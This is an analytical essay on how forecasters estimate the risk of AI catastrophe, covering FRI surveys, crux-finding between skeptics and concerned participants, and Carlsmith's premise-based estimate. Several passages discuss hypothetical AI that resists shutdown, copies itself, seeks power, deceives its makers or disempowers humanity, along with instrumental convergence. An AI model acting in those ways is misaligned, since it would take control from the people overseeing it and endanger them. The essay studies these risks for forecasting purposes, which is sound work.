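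FRI compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the accuracy scores cover everything from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, and a forecaster can do well on those without understanding AI. Karger had earlier made a more relevant comparison, between the third of participants who were most worried about AI and the third who were least worried. Their short-run forecasts hardly differed, so the outcomes of those forecasts can't show which group is right about 2100.

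Alexander reports that the estimate for an AI catastrophe on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He calculated that if the tournament's superforecasters had raised their estimate by the same factor, it would have gone from 2% to 5%. But when FRI went back to a few participants in May 2023, most didn't want to change their answers.

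I think the superforecasters' errors about AI are a reason to raise their estimate from 0.38% to around 1%, but the evidence doesn't support going much higher. Adopting the experts' 3% would give them too much credit. They also underestimated progress, so the same argument would raise their figure, though by less.

### The panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens first, are a better way to connect capabilities with catastrophe. FRI asks for them in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which started in June 2025. Every month the panel collects new predictions from AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters.

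In the ninth wave, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panelists answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

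| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

So the experts associate rapid progress with about five times the risk over the longer periods. Some of the extra risk may come from other ways that a world with rapid progress could differ from a slow one, such as weaker regulation or fiercer competition, so slowing AI down would not necessarily remove four-fifths of the danger.

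In 2026 the median expert gave a 10% chance of this kind of catastrophe even if AI progress is rapid, whereas in 2022 the tournament's AI experts gave 12% by 2100 without assuming anything about the speed of progress. AI has advanced faster than the 2022 experts predicted, so progress itself is unlikely to explain the lower figure. The figure probably fell because FRI asked different people, and the choice of experts seems to affect the forecast about as much as four years of news about AI. FRI recruited the tournament's experts partly through its own professional networks, and 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters.

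Superforecasters no longer seem to expect less from AI than experts do. In the ninth wave, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of a "major harm event" (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by 2050, compared with 62% for experts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s announcement of that wave gives only the experts' medians for mass death, a far larger harm. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the wave before, superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact on society by about twice as much as experts had since the previous summer. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

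The panel may still be underestimating AI capabilities. The nonprofit METR measures the longest software task, in hours of expert human work, that AI systems can complete at least 80% of the time. In the spring of 2026 that length was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

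The medians also do not show how much uncertainty there is, which is a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### Working out an overall probability

A reader who wants a single number from the panel has to decide how likely each scenario is. Suppose that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, and call the probability of rapid progress r. The probability of catastrophe by 2100 is then

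P = 2% × (1 − r) + 10% × r = 2% + 8% × r.

Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance gets a 4% probability of catastrophe, and someone who gives it a 75% chance gets 8%. The result stays between 2% and 10% whatever probability they give rapid progress. A person whose own estimate is 0.1% or 40% must therefore disagree with the median expert about how dangerous AI is at a given speed, not just about how fast AI will progress over the next few years.

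The formula is exact for one person's probabilities, but 2% and 10% are medians, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Take three imaginary experts:

| Expert | Catastrophe if slow | Catastrophe if rapid | Probability of rapid | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1.9% |
| B | 2% | 5% | 50% | 3.5% |
| C | 4% | 40% | 90% | 36.4% |
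| Median | 2% | 10% | 50% | 3.5% |

Putting the three medians into the formula gives 6%, but the experts' own median estimate is 3.5%. Doing the calculation for each person before taking the median avoids this discrepancy. FRI did this when it asked how much of all catastrophic risk comes from AI. The median of the respondents' individual ratios was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

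Many futures also lie between one where AI is an assistant and one where it outdoes the best humans at everything. When FRI asked in 2025 about the speed of progress, it included a moderate scenario as well. Suppose a reader gives slow progress 30%, moderate 50% and rapid 20%, and guesses that the risk under moderate progress is 5%. Her total is 0.3 × 2% + 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 10%, or 5.1%. The two-scenario formula would have given her 3.6%, because it treats every future that isn't rapid as slow. The difference depends on her guess for moderate progress, and a guess of 3% would bring her total down to 4.1%.

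The panel's 23% for rapid progress, which FRI first reported in 2025 and later corrected, can't be used for r because it was a forecast of how panelists would vote, not a probability of rapid progress. Using it anyway would give 2% + 8% × 0.23, or about 3.8%, but that result would be unsupported.

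## Finding out why two sides give different numbers

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed only because they had too many questions to discuss and too little time for AI. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with a smaller group that discussed only AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

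The organizers recruited 22 people. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organizers expected them to say more than 10%. To find them, the organizers started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Because the organizers chose people for their disagreement, the results can help explain why people hold each view but can't be used to estimate how common either view is.

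The skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk, and most of them also questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarize the other's view. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

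The two groups barely converged. The skeptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these changes overstate the effect of the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of those three went from 60% to 30%.

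One skeptic changed their forecast for a purely logical reason. They thought there was a 50% chance they would revise it within seven years, and realized that any revision would almost certainly be upward. Someone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now, so the skeptic multiplied theirs by ten.

The two sides disagreed widely even about a catastrophe that some people could survive. Their median probabilities for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were 32% and 1%. They did understand each other reasonably well. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written.

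### How to score a crux

The organizers asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would considerably change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues weight the size of each change by its probability, because a question about an alarming event can be a poor crux if hardly anyone expects the event to happen.

In one of their examples, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and in that case she would put the risk at 28%. Her estimate for the other case, x, follows from these numbers:

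20% = 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × x, so x is about 15.7%.

Learning the answer would therefore raise her estimate by 8 percentage points or lower it by 4.3. The expected size of the change is 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or about 5.6 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version of this calculation because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They work out how much learning the answer to Alice's crux would improve her expected logarithmic score on the main question, then divide that by the improvement she would get from knowing whether the catastrophe will happen. The result is about 2%.

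The low percentages in the study partly reflect its use of a logarithmic scale. Measured in percentage points, the oracle would change Alice's estimate by 32 points on average, and her crux is worth about 17% of the oracle's answer.

### The best cruxes, and how little they explained

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas and turned 37 of them into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will be settled by 2030. The table gives the median answers to six of those questions. For comparison, the groups' starting estimates were 0.1% and 25%.

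| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find that leading AI models can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Major powers are at declared war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
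| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

The question that brought the two sides' views closest together was whether METR or a similar group will find these three abilities in leading models. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

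Rosenberg and colleagues use the pair in the middle of the ranking, called Blake and Yael, as an example. Blake, a skeptic, puts the risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds the abilities, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's hardly changes, so the gap widens to about 30 points. If METR doesn't find them, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4% and the gap narrows to about 19. Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combine into 22%. On their logarithmic measure, the expected gap is 21.48 points, about 5% smaller than before. Averaging the two gaps, weighted by their probabilities, gives a similar 21.7.

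Yael would not expect the gap to shrink if she used only her own probabilities, because a consistent forecaster never expects her estimate to go up or down on average. The gap shrinks only because the calculation also gives some weight to Blake's view that the finding is unlikely. So if this crux brings the two sides together, the most likely reason is that several years pass without the finding and the concerned participants become less worried.

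The medians also don't show that some participants would change their estimates in opposite directions. If METR found the abilities, five concerned participants would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points. Another would lower their estimate from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a system that openly showed such abilities to its testers would probably be aligned.

Among the questions that would be settled by 2030, each group's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would learn most if superforecasters changed their minds, and concerned participants would learn most if alignment researchers did. The median skeptic would not change their forecast at all if alignment researchers became less worried. The likely reason is that people expect those they trust to change their minds only for good reasons.

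Some popular topics of public debate turned out to be useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not change their forecast after learning whether the American economy grows by 4% a year or whether the government requires AI systems to pass tests before release.

The mathematics question was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. The skeptics thought this twice as likely as the concerned participants did. But as a crux, the answer had no value to the median skeptic, and to the median concerned participant it had 0.3% of the value of the oracle's answer. Their 2023 answers suggest that even such a famous result would barely change their disagreement.

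Some of this failure was unavoidable. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance that she will ever raise it to 1%, so no crux can look very important to her in advance. If the concerned group is right about how likely the METR finding is, the median skeptic would learn over a hundred times more from that question than the skeptics expect. Nobody asked how the forecasts would change if several cruxes came true together, which could close much more of the gap than any single one.

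### The skeptics' thousand-year forecast

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes and a much longer period. In these questions, "powerful AI" means AI that outperforms people at the mental work in over 95% of economically relevant domains. The median estimates for six bad outcomes by 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
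| People deliberately use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| "Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction" | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction that neither people nor AI intended | 3% | 0.01% |
| Powerful AI, or people using it, reduces the population to under half its 2023 level | 5% | 1% |
| Median well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | 2% | 4% |
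| Median well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because of AI that nobody directed to do harm | 1% | 2.5% |

For comparison, the median country in the 2023 World Happiness Report scored about 5.7 out of 10. The organizers then asked when, if ever, at least one of these six things would happen:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
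| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would lead to at least one of these outcomes within a thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. Their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 had been much further apart, at 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned group. One skeptic remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

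The skeptics' 30% covers six outcomes, not just extinction, so it would be wrong to report it as their chance of extinction. Their medians for the three kinds of extinction before 2100 add up to 0.06%, and most of what worries them in that period is a world where people survive but live badly. For later centuries, the organizers did not ask how the probability divides among the six outcomes.

How much of the dispute is about timing depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The concerned group's estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. For the longer list of harms, it was less than five times as high by the same date and only 1.3 times as high over a thousand years. Most of the fall in the ratio therefore came from the longer list. In percentage points, the longer list widened the gap from about 20 to 27, and the longer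 period then narrowed it to 10.

The two groups nearly agree on how likely powerful AI is by 2100. The skeptics gave it a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But they disagree about when AI will have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Even an AI that can do 95% of mental work may leave important tasks that need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots may lag far behind software. People may also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The skeptics gave this a 20% chance by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Someone who expects four centuries between powerful AI and AI dominance will expect many more small accidents, and many more chances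 to learn from them, than someone who expects AI dominance by 2045.

### Two ways to reason about something new

The skeptics started by observing that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has been around for hundreds of thousands of years. They argued that a long chain of events would have to occur for everyone to die by 2100. Someone would have to build an AI far more capable than people, the AI would have to have goals that lead it to kill everyone, and people would have to fail to stop it.

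To kill everyone, the AI would then have to reach people in remote places. One skeptic mentioned Iqaluit, a town in northern Canada that people can reach only by air or sea. Another pointed out that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live off the land in rural areas. The skeptics also expected people to respond to danger. One of them, James, compared humanity to an immune system that reacts to each harmful AI, so that an early accident would make later ones less likely. They also doubted that many possible goals would require killing everyone, which Blake compared to hunting down every cockroach on Earth.

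The concerned participants started from the fact that people have never shared the planet with a more capable agent. The closest comparison they could find was the arrival of humans, which has often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents.

They also relied on an argument called instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent's final goal, it will usually do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so agents with very different goals may all try to acquire resources and resist shutdown. On this view, an AI might kill people without hating them, either by using up the resources they live on or because they could interfere with it. Meanwhile, competition pushes companies to build such systems before anyone knows how to align them, and governments tend to regulate only after something has gone wrong. One participant answered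 the point about remote towns by suggesting that an AI might first spend years winning public support and reshaping the world until few people lived out of reach.

A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that skeptics start by calculating the chance of extinction, while concerned people start by calculating the chance of survival. Suppose a skeptic thinks extinction requires five steps and gives each a 25% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Her total is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Suppose a concerned researcher thinks survival requires five things to go right and gives each a 95% chance. The chance of survival is then 0.95⁵, or 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of catastrophe. These made-up examples give results close to the medians the two groups started with, although neither person has given an extreme answer to any single question.

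Both calculations can go wrong. The skeptic may forget that the earlier steps make the later ones easier, since an AI that has escaped human control may not find the rest very hard. The concerned researcher assumes that a single failure is fatal, when people might recover from it. So it would help both to discuss what happens after the first serious failure. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that when the skeptics listed the concerned group's best arguments, they left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right.

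On one call, Blake told a concerned participant called Wesley that present safeguards did not look sufficient, and that he didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. Yet Blake put the risk at about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for the many developments nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why people should end up fine in 99% of those, since a random rearrangement of the universe's atoms would almost never contain living humans. But the future isn't random in that way, because it starts with eight billion people who want to survive, and with armies and intelligence agencies to help them, as another skeptic, Ike, pointed out elsewhere in the project. Ike's point justifies more optimism than Wesley's comparison suggests, but it isn't enough to justify an estimate of one in a thousand.

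Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the two groups differ in worldview, with the concerned participants more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader objected that nobody knows whether these participants trust such arguments in general or only about AI, which might be special pleading. Another thought the difference could come from the subject itself. Skeptics can point to history, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen.

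Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that doesn't persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. This is a serious objection, but those records mostly come from short-term questions about other subjects, and superforecasters' predictions about AI progress have since proved badly wrong.

Facts can still change people's estimates. One concerned participant lowered theirs from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that early humans had been less deadly to other human species than the participant had assumed.

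### Do skeptics just not know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) answered. They rated nine statements about AI and said how well they knew certain technical terms.

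The answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI. People in the other saw AI as an agent that is hard to control and expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation. They tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

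These are tendencies rather than two separate camps. Across the whole sample, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned and 43% said the risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. The detailed results show that 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Experts who knew less about it tended to agree more that catastrophic risks are overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

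Even a strong correlation would not show that the unconcerned experts are wrong. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program in the field. The low response rate adds to the uncertainty, as it did for the Expert Survey.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts. Field also had participants read one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed participants' views.

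The adversarial collaboration is better evidence on this point. Its skeptics spent weeks on the arguments, could summarize most of them accurately, and still ended with an estimate of 0.12%. If an expert has never heard an argument, her skepticism is little evidence of how good it is, but her ignorance is no reason to think the argument is better.

### What they disagree about in public

Koçak and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis without bringing anyone together, by analyzing Lex Fridman's interviews. In their paper, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, they identified 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They then had language models compare every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made over 9,000 pairs. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, compared with 37%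 for arguments about jobs and 26% for those about human relationships.

The speakers differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and says there would be no second chance, while LeCun expects gradual development in which each new threat leads to a countermeasure. The skeptics and concerned participants of 2023 had disagreed about much the same things.

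Guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample, and people may not say in an interview what convinced them. Still, two very different methods both suggest that the disagreement comes from predictions rather than values. That is encouraging, because new evidence can change predictions.

### A procedure for two people who disagree

Two people can do a small version of this at a kitchen table.

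1. Write down one event and one date, and have both people give a probability. Then do the same for a later date and for a milder event, such as the death of half of humanity. If the gap nearly disappears, the dispute was about timing or definitions.
2. List a few things that could happen in the next two or three years. For each one, both people say how likely it is, and what their estimate of catastrophe would be if it happened and if it didn't. The weighted average of those two estimates must equal the estimate they started with.
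3. Rank the cruxes by how much each person expects to move, as in Alice's case. Anyone with a very low estimate should also look at ratios, since going from 0.1% to 1% is a tenfold change.
4. Agree in advance on what counts as the event, who will judge it, and in which direction each person would move.

Suppose their crux is whether outside evaluators will find by the end of 2028 that a leading model can copy itself and evade shutdown. The concerned person gives this a 60% chance and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't, which comes to 20% overall. The skeptic gives it a 10% chance and puts the risk at 2% if it happens and 0.1% if it doesn't, which comes to about 0.3%.

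Either of them can now recalculate using the other's probability for the crux. The skeptic's estimate rises to about 1.2% with the concerned person's 60%. The concerned person's estimate falls to 7.5% with the skeptic's 10%, which closes more than half of the gap in percentage points. So they disagree partly about whether evaluators will find these abilities. But in both cases the concerned person's estimate is still more than fifteen times the skeptic's, so they also disagree about how dangerous AI is whatever the evaluators find. Their next crux should address that second disagreement, for example by asking whether a developer manages to regain control after a real escape.

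The part about direction matters because people can disagree about which way the same evidence points, even when it seems obvious to each of them. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a year of economic growth above 15% by 2070, ten participants said it would make them more worried about AI, eight said less, and four said it would make no difference. Vincent thought such growth would mean that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and would put the risk at 60%. Stella thought it would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI, and would put the risk at 1%. If two people hadn't settled this beforehand, they could see the same growth and each become more convinced of their own view.

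The answers also deserve more than a few minutes' thought. Concerned participants' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if two escalating AI disasters happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, and 17% when they spent about an hour.

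## Building an estimate and combining estimates that disagree

Most of the estimates so far are answers to a single question about the whole catastrophe. A forecaster can also break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities, which makes it easier to find the step that someone else rejects. The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy.

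### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith asks how likely it is that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 because of problems with their goals. The agents he considers outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand what they could do with power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

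| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such agents | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than agents that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
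| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gave the premise about safe agents only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless a system hid them. He also expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings before any agent did $1 trillion of damage. That is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, so he thought people might still recover control afterwards.

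Carlsmith asks readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". His overall estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the premises. He seems to have kept to it, since a 2023 summary by rileyharris of a shorter version of the report also gives that figure.

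Small changes to the premises' probabilities can change the product a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it from 5.1% to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8%. Two people could therefore differ by only twenty points on each of these premises and reach products more than six times apart. The same ten-point increase has a larger effect on a premise with a lower probability. Going from 40% to 50% multiplies the product by 1.25, while going from 80% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.125. A reader in 2026 who regards the first two premises as settled would get 9.9% without being any more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment.

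The total covers only one route to catastrophe. It leaves out people misusing AI and power-seeking that doesn't fit all the premises, such as by a dangerous agent that someone builds out of curiosity. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for that kind of power-seeking. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later revised to about 4%.

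### Does multiplying steps make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should estimate probabilities this way. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains his objection with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%, and he won the nomination.

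Silver's arithmetic was correct. His mistake was probably that he didn't imagine how strong a candidate Trump would be if he had already passed four stages. Arbital adds that people tend to give middling probabilities to anything, so a skeptic can make almost any event look improbable by listing more stages. Some stages may also turn out to be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a fight at the convention.

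titotal agrees that Silver ignored the connections between stages but would keep the method. Winning a nomination really does take several steps, and a forecaster who forgot that would have overrated earlier outsiders, such as Herman Cain, who led for a while and then faded.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, makes the same objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%. Multiplying six such steps gives 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. He suspects this mostly explains Carlsmith's 5%.

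We can check this because several people have estimated the risk in more than one way. Carlsmith and Soares each gave figures for six premises and for a shorter version of the argument with three. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. They estimated the probabilities of six similar steps and also answered a direct question about the risk from an out-of-control AI. Both estimates assumed that someone invents AGI.

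| Who | Six steps | Three steps | Direct question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 4.6% | |
| Soares | 69% | 77% | |
| Bates's 42 respondents | 18.7% | | 23.2% |
| The 14 of them who called themselves experts | 29.6% | | 39.1% |

In three of the four rows, the six-step answer is lower than the three-step one, as Soares would predict, but never by more than about a quarter. Soares's own estimate is over thirteen times Carlsmith's whether they use six steps or three, so the number of steps explains very little of their disagreement, which is mainly about AI. The test isn't strict, because people who answer twice can adjust their answers to match, and Carlsmith says he tried to keep his consistent.

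Soares also thinks Carlsmith should have broken survival into steps, rather than catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently. If those have chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares made up these numbers to illustrate the approach. Teshi noticed that concerned participants in 2023 also started from the chance of survival.

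Carlsmith replies that people might survive without meeting all three requirements. They could, for example, have less than twenty years and still solve an easy version of the problem. If the chance of survival were 30% whenever at least one requirement failed, the overall chance would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, which is about twice 22.5%.

Soares (2022) makes a longer version of the argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He lists over a dozen things that need to go right and puts the probability of ruin above 90%. He admits that they are correlated, because a civilization competent enough to manage one would probably manage others, so survival is more likely than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest. But he thinks the response to Covid showed how incompetent governments are. One commenter on the post objected that Soares never states a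 crucial premise, which is that an early AI system would defeat people if it turned against them.

Listing many routes to disaster can inflate an estimate, just as listing many requirements can deflate it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes this point about events that can happen in several ways. Suppose five independent routes to catastrophe each have a 1% chance. The chance of at least one is 4.9%. A forecaster who feels that 1% would be overconfident and writes 5% for each route gets 22.6%.

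A single vivid story can also make a catastrophe seem too likely, and breaking the story into steps is a good way to correct for this. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* describes an experiment on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things together are more probable than one of them alone. In it, 68% of subjects thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers. The extra detail made the story more believable but could only make it less probable. A detailed account of an AI that deceives its makers, copies itself and releases a virus may be convincing for the same reason.

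Carlsmith defends multiplying the probabilities of separate steps because some claims do require several things to happen. His example is someone who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, and objections to multiplying are no reason to give that a high probability. He thinks his own argument needs at least two or three separate steps, since someone has to build the AI before it can defeat everyone.

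A forecaster can guard against both errors by estimating the probability of catastrophe directly, then from the steps that would lead to it, and then from the steps that would lead to survival. If the answers differ a lot, the forecaster probably set at least one step's probability without fully assuming that the earlier steps had happened. For instance, Carlsmith told Soares that he was considering a higher probability that humanity would permanently lose power once AI had already done $1 trillion of damage. Raising that premise from 40% to 80% would double his overall estimate to 10.3%.

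### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) is the probability of X assuming A. Say there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The flawed case then contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the sound case adds only about one in a billion. The overall probability is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

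A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Another study they cite found that about 11% of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. A risk assessment can also use a bad theory, or a bad model of a good theory. To get P(A), Ord and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct.

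Physicists faced this problem over the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. A physicist may calculate such a number correctly, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. A second, independent argument for safety therefore helps more than an even smaller calculated probability. In the one-in-a-billion example, if a second argument also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall probability falls to about two in a billion.

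The correction is large only for extreme estimates. Suppose a skeptic has an argument that the probability of AI catastrophe is 0.01%, is 90% sure of the argument, and would say 5% without it. Her overall probability should be 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.5%, which is fifty times the argument's figure. Very high estimates come down for the same reason. Someone whose argument implies 95%, who is 80% sure of it and would otherwise say 10%, should say 78%. An estimate of 10% hardly changes if the argument behind it is unlikely to be flawed.

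When an argument for safety fails, we go back to what we would have believed without it. For most far-fetched stories that is already a minute probability, so allowing for flawed arguments doesn't inflate every far-fetched risk. It would if P(X | not A) were always one in a thousand. Imagine a million unrelated stories about how the world might end this century. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of coming true, the chance that at least one would is 63%, so nobody can consistently give them all that probability unless they also think the world will probably end this century.

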